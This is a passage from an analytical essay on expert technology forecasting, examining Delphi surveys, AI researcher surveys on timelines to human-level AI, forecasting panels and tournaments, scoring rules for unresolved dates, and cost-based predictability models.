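The most cautious experts also revised their answers in the second round. They changed about a quarter of the technological dates they had put in 2031 or later, and nearly nine in ten of those changes moved the date at least five years earlier. Opinions on whether a topic would be realized at all also became more optimistic. About 12% of "don't know" answers and 8% of "will not be realized" answers became "will be realized", while only about 0.1% of "will be realized" answers became "will not be realized". The second-round results alone therefore leave out some of the doubt that experts first expressed.

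The narrower answers could make a better forecast if experts with poor guesses defer to better-informed colleagues or learn something from the panel's answers. But experts may also defer because the majority looks authoritative or because agreeing is easier. The dates come closer together in all these cases, so narrower answers alone don't show that the forecast has improved.

In a simple model, each expert's error is the sum of an error shared by the panel and an error of their own. If everyone moves halfway to the panel's mean, each expert's distance from that mean halves, but the mean and the shared error don't change. The average expert therefore becomes more accurate without improving the panel's forecast. The forecast improves only if the experts' revisions are, on balance, in the right direction.

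Yokoo and Koshiba did not test this because the outcomes were still in the future. They describe the first-round dates as slightly optimistic, but their evidence is that the second-round dates were later, which doesn't show that the later dates were more accurate. About two thirds of the topics in the first five Japanese surveys eventually came true, but that count doesn't show which round's dates were closer.

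They give an example of a minority forecast that convergence can hide. A few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some respondents to a Japanese survey wrote that an early breakthrough was possible, but the majority's dates did not reflect that possibility. This single case was chosen in hindsight, and many other minority forecasts must have been wrong. Still, the institute considered the loss of such forecasts serious enough to base its main analysis of the tenth survey on the first round.

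Yokoo and Koshiba nevertheless suggest that repeated rounds could help with emerging technologies, where even knowledgeable people are unsure. This seems doubtful if the aim is to measure uncertainty, because a narrow range would be most misleading on these topics. Repeating the survey makes more sense if the second round leads experts to exchange reasons, and Yokoo and Koshiba also propose workshops for deeper discussion. Either way, publishing both rounds takes almost no extra work and lets readers see how much agreement the procedure produced.

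### A most likely year, plus or minus

TechCast, a forecasting project led by William Halal of George Washington University, collects estimates from a standing panel of about 130 experts and updates the estimates as new information comes in. Its editors first gather background material, such as market figures, adoption levels and other people's forecasts, and the experts then enter their estimates online. Halal (2016), in *IT, Digital Economy, and Global Change*, gives some results as a most likely year with a margin. The panel expected AI to replace routine knowledge work around 2025, plus or minus six years, and half the world to be on the internet by 2019, plus or minus two.

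The margins can make one topic look harder to date than another, which a list of years can't do. But Halal's slides don't give the probability that a date falls within its margin, or specify whether the margins measure disagreement among the experts or each expert's own uncertainty. If "plus or minus six years" is one standard deviation on a bell curve, the 10% quantile of the AI forecast is 2017. If it is a 90% range, the 10% quantile is 2020. A planner who needs an early date would be off by three years if they guessed the wrong meaning.

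TechCast's technology forecasts have dates but no probability that the event ever happens. For another set of possible events, TechCast gives probabilities without dates. Halal gives a 51% probability that the "Singularity" arrives and a 33% probability of weather control.

Halal also claims that the process cuts uncertainty from 100% to about 30%, and that the average error is plus one or minus three years. The percentages have no clear unit, since he defines the starting point as 100%. The error figure is more meaningful, but it comes from the project itself, and the slides don't list the forecasts behind it or show whether it leaves out events that are running late.

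### How interviews change stated confidence

Energy researchers have gone further in recording individual uncertainty. Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence*, pooled 16 studies in which 169 experts forecast costs in 2030 for nuclear power, solar power, biofuels, bioelectricity and carbon capture. The studies provided each expert's 10%, 50% and 90% points, which allowed the researchers to calculate a relative range:

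(90% point − 10% point) / 50% point.

An expert who gives 6, 10 and 16 cents per kilowatt-hour has a relative range of 1.

Experts who answered in person gave relative ranges 33% wider than experts who answered online or by post, after allowing for the technology, the expert's background and the level of research funding. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of experts in private firms. European experts' ranges were 12% narrower than American experts', mostly because of biofuels. Carbon capture had the widest ranges, 63% wider than those for solar power.

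The remote studies had tried to reduce overconfidence. One online survey on nuclear power, for example, warned experts about it, asked for the extreme values before the middle one, and had them imagine the truth falling outside their range. Nemet and colleagues suggest that a trained interviewer can reduce overconfidence further by asking follow-up questions. The interview ranges were wider because their best-case costs were lower, not because their worst-case costs were higher, so the interviews seem to have made experts think of more ways to succeed.

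The researchers didn't assign people to interviews at random, though. As Nemet and colleagues acknowledge, experts who agree to a long conversation may already have broader views. The formula could also account for part of the difference, because dividing by the median makes a range look wider when the median falls. If the expert above kept the extremes at 6 and 16 cents but lowered the median to 8, the relative range would rise to 1.25. The forecasts are for 2030, so nobody can say yet whether the wider ranges are better calibrated. Nemet and colleagues advise against favouring Americans and academics just to get wider ranges, because a panel needs a broad mix of expertise.

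All these forecasts are of costs, and they give only a little information about dates. If an expert gives a 10% chance that solar power will cost 6 cents or less in 2030, the chance that it will have reached 6 cents at some time by 2030 is at least 10%. That is one point on the distribution of dates for solar power at 6 cents. The expert's median cost of 10 cents gives a point on the distribution for a different event, solar power at 10 cents. To learn when the 6-cent target becomes likely, an interviewer would have to repeat the question for later years or ask for dates directly. It is unknown whether a personal interview would widen the range of those dates by a third.

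The studies also asked experts to forecast costs under different levels of public research funding. More funding generally lowered the best-case costs, but its effect on the ranges is less clear. The published paper's abstract reports that higher spending increases uncertainty. In the accepted manuscript, however, Nemet and colleagues found no significant effect across the five technologies together, though the ranges were wider for solar power and narrower for biofuels. The funding levels were also not very comparable, since "high" meant twice the usual budget in some studies and ten times in another.

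Nemet and colleagues take this to mean that governments shouldn't wait for research to resolve the uncertainty. But the experts gave their ranges before any of the extra research had happened, so the ranges include both the uncertainty that research will remove and the uncertainty that will remain. We can't tell from the ranges alone whether waiting would help.

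## Surveys of AI experts

Surveys of AI researchers ask for dates directly. In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked each respondent for the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

Quantiles show how uncertain each respondent is, but both the dates and the uncertainty can depend on who responds. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from a list of the 100 most cited authors in AI. Another 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and people who work on building it may be inclined to expect it early. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, and those at a conference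 on human-level AI gave earlier dates with less uncertainty.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Of the 1,634 contacted, 352 responded. The survey also used a stricter milestone, *high-level machine intelligence*, defined as machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. On average, respondents gave this a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since repeated the survey with larger samples.

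### One question in two forms

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the 2023 round, which surveyed people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues. Invitations went to 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) responded. The invitation said little about the subject and offered $50, because a pilot had shown that payment brought in more people. Both steps make it less likely that only people with strong views on AI's future took part. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans. This eases the concern about bias, but it also means that most respondents were estimating the date of an event they had not thought about much.

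Some respondents had trouble with the format. The researchers discarded 555 answers, about 3% of the total, because they gave lower probabilities for later dates, and the probability that an event has already happened can't fall over time. They also discarded answers that added up to 100% from people who had made this mistake elsewhere. Those people may have been dividing the probability between periods, as in the bin method, instead of giving a running total.

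Each randomly chosen half of the sample kept one format throughout, either naming years for fixed probabilities or giving probabilities for fixed years. For high-level machine intelligence the fixed years were 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. (Most other questions used 50 years instead of 40, a mismatch that began as a mistake in an earlier survey and stayed for consistency.)

The pooled answers reached 50% after 17 years for the half of respondents given fixed probabilities, and after 34 years for the half given fixed years. Counting from 2023, the 50% point falls in 2040 or 2057, depending on the question format. Respondents were randomly assigned to the formats, so a difference in their opinions about AI is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The difference was in the same direction in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

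The combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Changing the question made more difference than the events of that period. The 13-year shift still seems real, because both surveys used both formats and the fixed-probability answers alone also moved significantly earlier.

The researchers treat these framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They mention a more extreme effect in another study, which asked college graduates about the risk that AI poses to human existence. Respondents who saw examples of the odds of rare events gave answers almost a million times lower than those who didn't. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but nobody has shown which of the two formats makes their dates more accurate.

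### From three answers to a curve

The researchers combined the answers by fitting a gamma curve to each person's three points and then averaging the curves year by year. The fitting matters more for the fixed-year half. Suppose a respondent gives high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance within 10 years, 19% within 20 and 34% within 40. One gamma curve fits these answers almost perfectly and reaches 50% after 66 years, although the respondent gave no estimate beyond 40 years. If the respondent thought the chance would level off at 40%, it would never reach 50%, but every gamma curve climbs towards 100%. People in the fixed-probability half choose the 50% year themselves, so it depends less on the fitted curve. Some of the framing effect might therefore come from the analysis.

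When people in the fixed-probability half answered "never", the researchers entered 100 million years, because fitting a curve requires a number. They report that the choice of number made no difference to the results. But a gamma curve can't represent someone who gives the event a 60% chance of ever happening, so the survey doesn't separate how likely people think the event is from when they expect it.

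Averaging the researchers' curves gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, but the typical researcher's estimate may differ from that average. For example, the average would be 10% if one researcher in five gave it 50% and the other four gave it 0%. A minority with early dates can largely determine the early part of the pooled curve, which is the part that planners worried about being late will look at.

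The pooled curve reaches 50% in 2047, while the median researcher in Adamczewski's analysis gives only a 20% chance by 2048, partly because Adamczewski combines the question about tasks with one about occupations. A reader who sees one of these figures in a headline cannot infer the other.

The band around the published curve is a 95% confidence interval for the average opinion of researchers like those surveyed, though it is easy to misread. It was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 because more people answered, and the paper warns that their predictions had not converged. Quadrupling a sample roughly halves the width of such a band, and a sample of a million would leave almost no band, even if people were as divided and unsure as before.

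### Every task and every occupation

The survey also asked about *full automation of labor*, the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concern feasibility rather than adoption, and exclude jobs for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

The respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, much later than their estimates for high-level machine intelligence. Yet an occupation is made up of tasks, so it seems that machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence.

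The gap appears in every round of the survey, including the latest, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, that round had a 10% response rate and the analysis covered 1,580 respondents. The table shows the year in which each pooled forecast reaches 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
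|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says that its authors don't know the reason, but the questions differ in a few ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all of them. The phrase "every task" may make people think of ordinary tasks, most of which look manageable.

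In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, the median respondent saw a 50% chance that AI could do 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years, and 99% of them in 50 years. The last nine percentage points doubled the time, which suggests that the last few tasks matter a lot to a forecast. If people who read "every task" pictured nearly every task, and people who read "all occupations" thought of the last one to be automated, the two groups were forecasting different events.

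A single date for "human-level AI" is therefore of very little use to a planner without the exact question. Under the readiness rule, a government that thinks being late is nine times as bad as being early would use the 10% date, which in 2023 was 2027 or 2037 depending on the wording. A government that thinks the two errors are equally bad would use the median, and the 2023 medians for the two wordings are 69 years apart.

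Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for every task came forward by 13 years and the date for every occupation by 48. The remaining wait fell by about 35% in both cases, from 37 years to 24 for tasks and from 142 to 93 for occupations. The same proportional change in the expected pace of progress can move a distant date by many more years than a near one, so the 48 years shouldn't be read as a bigger change of mind about occupations.

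Another part of the survey gives a rough check on these dates. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. This is fairly close to the 24 years estimated for every task and far from the 93 for every occupation. The calculation ignores acceleration, although 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field and only 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

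### A panel that gives ranges

The Forecasting Research Institute, by contrast, surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes the first three surveys of 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also surveys members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the experts explained their forecasts in writing.

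Most of the report's examples are quantities in a set year, for which panelists give 25%, 50% and 75% points. The median expert's 50% point for the share of American working hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 was 18%, and the 25% point was 9%. So the median expert saw a three in four chance that the share would be at least 9%. A planner who wants a 10% or 90% point has to extrapolate, because the panel doesn't give one.

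Murphy and colleagues combined the individual ranges into pooled distributions. Across all questions on which panelists could express uncertainty, 49% of the variation in these distributions came from uncertainty within each person's forecast and 51% from disagreement between people.

The usual arithmetic for such a split is

total variance = average variance within each forecast + variance of the forecasts' means.

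For example, five As have medians that run from 2034 to 2046. If each A's distribution is a bell curve with ten years between its 10% and 90% points, its variance is 15.2. The variance of the five means is 18. The total is 33.2, of which 46% comes from the spread within each distribution and 54% from disagreement between the As, nearly the same as in the institute's panel.

The split measures proportions, so it doesn't show how uncertain a panel is. If the As' medians were ten times as far apart and their ranges ten times as wide, the shares would still be 46% and 54%. The split also depends on people's ranges being the right width. In the experiments on quiz questions, people often gave ranges at most half as wide as they should have been. If this panel's ranges were half as wide as they should be, correcting them would quadruple their variance and raise the share from within-person uncertainty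 from 49% to 79%.

The 51% is also not necessarily the part that more research or discussion could remove, because experts may disagree about something that nobody can find out in advance, or all be unsure about something that a test will settle next year. The formula has the same form as the one for the 2028 materials test, but its second part is the variance between people rather than between possible test results. Neither share in the institute's split measures predictability. The examples are also mostly shares and scores in set years, so there is little reason to expect a half-and-half split for dates.

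Experts can also disagree widely on questions that have no range. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and another quarter gave less than 30%. Mathematicians had solved one of these seven famous mathematics problems when the experts answered.

### Watching forecasts move

Asking a panel the same question twice can show how responsive its forecasts are. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. The institute reports that the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 over the nine months, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50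 to 7.89.

The average changed little because many larger changes by individuals cancelled out. Fifteen per cent of the participants moved up by more than a full level and 11% moved down by more than one. If panelists had said in 2025 how far they expected their forecasts to move, the institute could now check whether they were right.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes an earlier, smaller survey, which in 2019 again asked some of the 2016 respondents for dates. The year by which their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. New respondents in 2019 gave 2060 for machines that could do all or almost all human tasks. Without the repeat interviews, expert opinion would have seemed unchanged.

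### When most of the panel will agree

Superforecasters largely agreed with the experts about AGI in the spring 2026 survey. The median forecast in both groups was an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI happens, the median year for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

The institute asks separately whether AGI will arrive and when, which avoids the main problem with gamma curves. The answers also allow a rough estimate of the early date that cautious planners need. If AGI has an 80% chance of arriving this century, an overall chance of 10% corresponds to a 12.5% chance assuming it arrives. A bell curve through the median expert's 25% and 50% points, 2039 and 2050, puts the overall chance at 10% in 2031, and a straight line from zero in 2026 puts it there in 2032 or 2033. Both estimates treat medians from separate answers as one person's views, and perhaps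 no expert on the panel holds exactly that combination.

The institute asked when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which may differ from when an expert thinks AGI will exist. An expert who expects AGI in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it counts, should answer 2050. An expert who thinks the panel will agree too soon should give a date earlier than their own estimate for AGI. A vote gives the question a definite answer, which "when will AGI exist?" lacks, but the forecast then includes uncertainty about how the panel will vote as well as about the technology.

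The institute's post defines AGI in two ways. The main text compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals, but a footnote compares it with top human performance, which is a higher bar. The institute's 2050 date is also hard to compare with the 2047 date in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The 2047 date is for a milestone that includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while the institute's AGI can cost five times as much. These events could easily happen decades apart, although the forecast dates differ by only three years.

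### A vote share reported as a probability

An earlier question also relied on a future vote, and the institute misreported the answers as probabilities. In 2025 it gave panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as the best match for what had happened. In the first edition of their report, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario and a 28% chance of the slow one.

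A critic on an online forum objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who is certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" and an expert who thinks there is a 30% chance that everyone will choose it might both answer 30%.

Suppose *p* is the expert's probability that progress really is rapid, *a* is the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" in that case, and *b* is the share that would choose it anyway. The expected share is then

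p × a + (1 − p) × b.

The expected share of the panel choosing "rapid" equals *p*, the probability of rapid progress, only if everyone would choose "rapid" when progress was rapid (*a* is 100%) and no one would when it wasn't (*b* is zero). If 60% would choose it when progress was rapid and 20% when it wasn't, an expected share of 23% means that *p* is only 7.5%. Respondents may also have given the share they thought most likely instead of the average over all the possibilities, in which case even less can be inferred about *p*.

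One of the report's authors, speaking personally, defended the question, arguing that asking people to predict others' judgments is an established technique when a question can't be settled objectively, and that it lets the institute reward accuracy. This is a good reason to ask for vote shares, but the answers still aren't probabilities. In late 2025 the institute corrected the report and its online summary to state that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will say the world most closely matches the rapid scenario.

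The critic also objected to the scenarios. In the slow one, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists had no option for anything slower. The author replied that "best match" covers slower worlds too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Even so, calling this scenario "slow" may have led people to treat it as the least that could happen. Murphy and colleagues' summary adds to the problem by describing it as progress that levels off close to current abilities, which doesn't match the scenario's text.

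Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) makes a related complaint about a later institute survey on when AI would beat the superforecasters' benchmark. It argues that the institute's blog post left out important nuances from the full report. Good Judgment is a forecasting firm that promotes its own superforecasters, so it has an interest in how people read the survey's results.

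### What else to ask AI experts

An earlier project, Modeling Transformative AI Risks, planned to ask experts for much more than dates. Its team was building a diagram of the debate about AI's dangers, with disputed claims as nodes and links showing how one claim bears on another. The team would use probabilities for the claims to estimate the probabilities of different kinds of catastrophe. It needed experts to supply the probabilities for the claims and to judge whether the diagram had the right structure.

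It proposed starting with the meanings of words, because a date for high-level machine intelligence is of little use if respondents understand the phrase differently or reject the concept. In a *pile sort*, the interviewer gives an expert cards with terms on them and asks the expert to group them in any way that seems useful. The expert explains the choices aloud, adds missing terms and copies any card that belongs in two piles. The interviewer asks why certain cards go together and whether other experts would agree. Pile sorts with terms such as "every task" and "every occupation" might have shown why the survey answers are so far apart.

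The team planned to ask experts either how confident they were in their numerical estimates or for a full distribution of outcomes. It also planned to record their confidence in the disputed assumptions behind an estimate, and leaned towards representing that confidence as a distribution over probabilities. For example, an expert might say that the chance of an event by 2040 is 50% but could reasonably be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The interviewer would also need to ask what might move the expert's estimate within that range.

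The plan also included *meta-uncertainties*, the team's term for doubts that apply to the whole exercise. These included whether anyone can forecast this far ahead, whether expert elicitation works, whether the diagram has the right structure, and whether analysts are comparing AI with the right past cases. If long-range forecasting turned out to be very unreliable, the team would put less trust in all of the model's conclusions.

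This is the closest the plan comes to measuring predictability, but it is a single judgment about the whole field. An AI system's score on a test next year is surely easier to predict than the automation of the last human occupation, and a general discount can't show that difference. It is also unclear how the discount should change one's beliefs. Someone who distrusts a forecast of 2040 might keep the same median and widen the range, or move towards a different estimate.

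The team's example of a conditional answer is more promising. An expert might expect computer hardware to improve at one rate if AI speeds up economic growth and at another if it doesn't. Experts could give dates in the same way. Suppose an expert puts a milestone around 2035 if growth speeds up and around 2055 if it doesn't, with equal odds and a standard deviation of five years in each case. The variance within each case is 25 and the variance between the two is 100, so learning whether growth speeds up would remove 80% of the total variance. That percentage measures predictability as this expert sees it, as long as the expert would find out about growth well before the milestone. Getting it takes only a few more questions than asking for the date alone.

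The project doesn't appear to have published any results from outside experts. When the team described the plan, it had tried the pile sort only among its own members, and the next steps depended on the feedback it received. It had not settled on a way to represent uncertainty, and it had found no way to summarise the pile sorts without long discussion. The method would therefore be hard to use with 2,778 people, though a few dozen interviews might be enough to find out how the larger survey's respondents understood the events whose dates they were estimating.

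## What past forecasts and past data show about predictability

Even if every respondent understands an event in the same way, nobody can tell from a survey alone whether its dates are accurate. Checking them requires outcomes. For new technology, these come in slowly, and the early ones are a biased sample because quick successes come first.

### Scoring a forecast before the event

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance. If the penalty is the gap between the forecast and the outcome (counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't), the average penalty is 0.42 for reporting 30% and only 0.30 for reporting 0%, so the forecaster does better by calling the event impossible. The Brier score removes this incentive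 by squaring the gap. The average penalty for reporting 30% is then 0.21, while the penalty for reporting 0% is still 0.30.

Dates are harder to score because some events haven't happened yet. Statisticians call such a date *right-censored*, meaning "we know only that the event had not happened up to a certain time" (*Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, 2023).

Dropping unresolved events rewards overoptimism. If 100 prototypes all follow A's date distribution exactly, about 50 of them will exist by 2040, A's median. A planner who scores only those 50 will find that every one arrived by the median, so A will look too pessimistic despite having been exactly right. The forecaster who does best under this procedure doubles A's probability for every date up to 2040, giving 20% by 2036 instead of 10%, and 100% by 2040 instead of 50%.

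Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, cut off the forecast in the same way as the outcome. They merge everything the expert expected after the cut-off into a single result, "not yet", and apply a proper rule to what remains. With the logarithmic score the penalty is

−ln f(y) if the event happened in year y, and −ln(1 − F(c)) if it hadn't happened by the cut-off c,

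where f(y) is the probability the expert gave to that year. Suppose the planner scores A and B at the end of 2046, using straight lines between their quantiles. If the prototype arrived in 2041, A gave that year 6.7% and B gave it 1.1%, so their penalties are 2.7 and 4.5. If it still doesn't exist, A gave that result 10% and B gave it 43%, and the penalties are 2.3 and 0.8. Nobody has to wait until 2075 to compare them.

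The score can't test what the experts said about later years, though. If a third expert agreed with B up to 2046 but thought that a prototype not built by then would never be built, that expert and B would get identical scores.

Events often have different cut-offs, for instance because someone stopped tracking some of them early. The method then assumes that, given what is known about an event, the time when tracking stopped is unrelated to when the event happens. A survey that drops topics once they look hopeless breaks this assumption. The scores also depend on how the analyst fills in what nobody observed. In simulations by Jonkers and colleagues, scores that used the forecast itself to fill these gaps sometimes ranked a wrong forecast above the true one.

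### Japan's topics, two decades later

For Japan's ninth national Delphi survey, in 2009, twelve expert panels reviewed the topics from the first five surveys and classified them as fully realized, partially realized or not realized. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, reports that about 70% of the topics had been at least partially realized. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the realization rate a little under 20 years after each survey.

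| Survey | Year of assessment | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

For the 1992 survey, the success rate is 68% if partially realized topics count and 10% if they don't. The panels called a topic partially realized if some of its content had come about, or if it had come true from some points of view but not others. One 1992 topic was that human efforts would help bring the Earth's heat budget into balance. The assessment at the end of 2009 lists it as partially realized, seven years ahead of schedule.

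The topics changed between surveys, so the fall in full realization from 28% to 10% doesn't show that the experts got worse. Near-term topics made up 24% of the first survey and only 2% of the fifth. Topics about widespread use also became more common, and *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* notes that these are hard to judge and so are often rated "partly" realized.

These figures do not measure how accurate the predicted dates were. Yokoo explains that the assessment did not compare predicted with actual years because it can be hard to say in which year a topic came true. The 70% is better read as an estimate of *c*, the chance that a topic happens at all. The share of fully realized topics rises as a survey ages, but the unrealized 30% hardly shrinks. Some of those topics were too hard to achieve in the time span, and others no longer served a purpose. In the fourth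 and fifth surveys, a rival technology was a reason for about 30% of the failures.

Experts' forecasts for single topics have been both too early and too late. In 1977 experts expected techniques for preventing the spread of cancer to be in practical use by 1993. The next three surveys moved the date to around 2000, then to 2002 or 2005, then to 2007 or 2011. By 2009 experts expected a drug by 2023, so the forecast date had slipped 30 years in 32 years. Cloning came sooner than expected. The 1997 survey put the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015, but Dolly the sheep was announced just after the experts had answered.

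The number of topics that came true early also differed by field. Of the 46 life science topics that the 1992 panel expected after 2010, the assessors judged that 29 had come true at least partly by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics had come true early. Yokoo suspects a stereotype that anything in life science must take a long time.

### Whether and when

Fye and colleagues (2013) looked at timing in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They tested nine attributes of a forecast and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts were more accurate than qualitative ones, and accuracy was higher over short horizons than long ones. The forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, so adding a fixed number of years to every forecast would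 not have helped. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the reason isn't clear from the data.

Experts made the most forecasts of events that later happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. But experts usually choose what to predict, and if a panel sticks to likely events, many of them will happen.

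The result about timing has a selection problem too. A forecast's error in years can be measured only after the event has happened. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 and still unfulfilled in 2013 is off by at least three years, perhaps forty, but an average over realized events excludes it. This affects long-range forecasts most, because they have had the least time to overrun, so the true effect of the horizon may be larger than measured. Judging what counts as realized also takes interpretation, and Fye and colleagues found that forecasts from government documents needed more of it than others.

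### The tournament check

Forecasting tournaments avoid much of this because their organizers write down in advance how each question will resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about dangers to humanity and related trends. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's 2025 report, scores the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

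The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge across many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
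| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 9% chance will sometimes happen. The four results also share a cause, so they count as fewer than four separate surprises. But however closely they are linked, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which superforecasters put at 2.3%.

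The Olympiad question also shows how selection can affect a check of tournament forecasts. The institute's chart shows forecasts of the year in which AI would win gold, so if AI systems had fallen short in 2025, the question would presumably still be open and missing from the check. Without it, the average probability given to the AI results rises from 24.6% to 30% for experts and from 9.7% to 12% for superforecasters, but both groups still appear to have expected slower progress than occurred.

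Forecasters expected climate technology to progress faster than it did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted a median of 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Forecasts on the AI questions had been too slow, but correcting for that by moving every date earlier would have made the climate forecasts worse.

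Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individuals in both groups did no better than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about rare events that didn't occur or quantities that change slowly. The no-change formula would have done much worse on the AI benchmarks alone.

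### Measuring predictability from costs

Records of a technology's cost contain much more data than records of a milestone, because they have a number for every year instead of a single date. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) use cost records to measure predictability without asking anyone for an opinion.

Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year, so the natural logarithm of the cost falls roughly along a straight line, by *g* a year. Actual costs deviate from this line, so Farmer and Lafond add a random shock with standard deviation *K* to each year's change in the logarithm. The cost does not tend to return to its old line after a shock, so the model is a *random walk with drift*. To forecast the cost *t* years ahead, they average the last *m* yearly changes and extend that trend.

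The forecast can miss for two reasons. Each future year brings a new shock with variance K², which adds K²t over *t* years. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, with variance K²/m, and this mistake grows in proportion to the horizon, so it adds K²t²/m. If the shocks are independent, the error variance is

K²(t + t²/m).

The K²t term comes from chance, so more past data cannot reduce it. The K²t²/m term comes from not knowing the trend exactly, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. At a horizon of 20 years, error in the trend accounts for 80% of the variance with five past changes (*m* = 5) and 38% with 33. The analyst also has to estimate *K*. Dividing the squared errors by the estimated K² instead of the true value multiplies their expected size by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when *m* is 5.

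Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by *hindcasting*. They chose a past year, fitted the trend to the six most recent years of costs at that point, and forecast the cost in each later year. They repeated this from every possible starting year for 53 technologies, which gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's estimated *K* so that they could pool errors across technologies as different as milk and transistors.

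The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond explain this by allowing shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. They set the strength of this effect (a parameter called θ) at 0.63, which nearly doubles the variance over long horizons when the trend is estimated from a long record. With this change, the model matched the errors well at almost every horizon. However, they chose 0.63 to fit those same errors, and a direct estimate from the cost records gave only 0.25. Some of the effect may therefore be a correction for other things the model leaves out.

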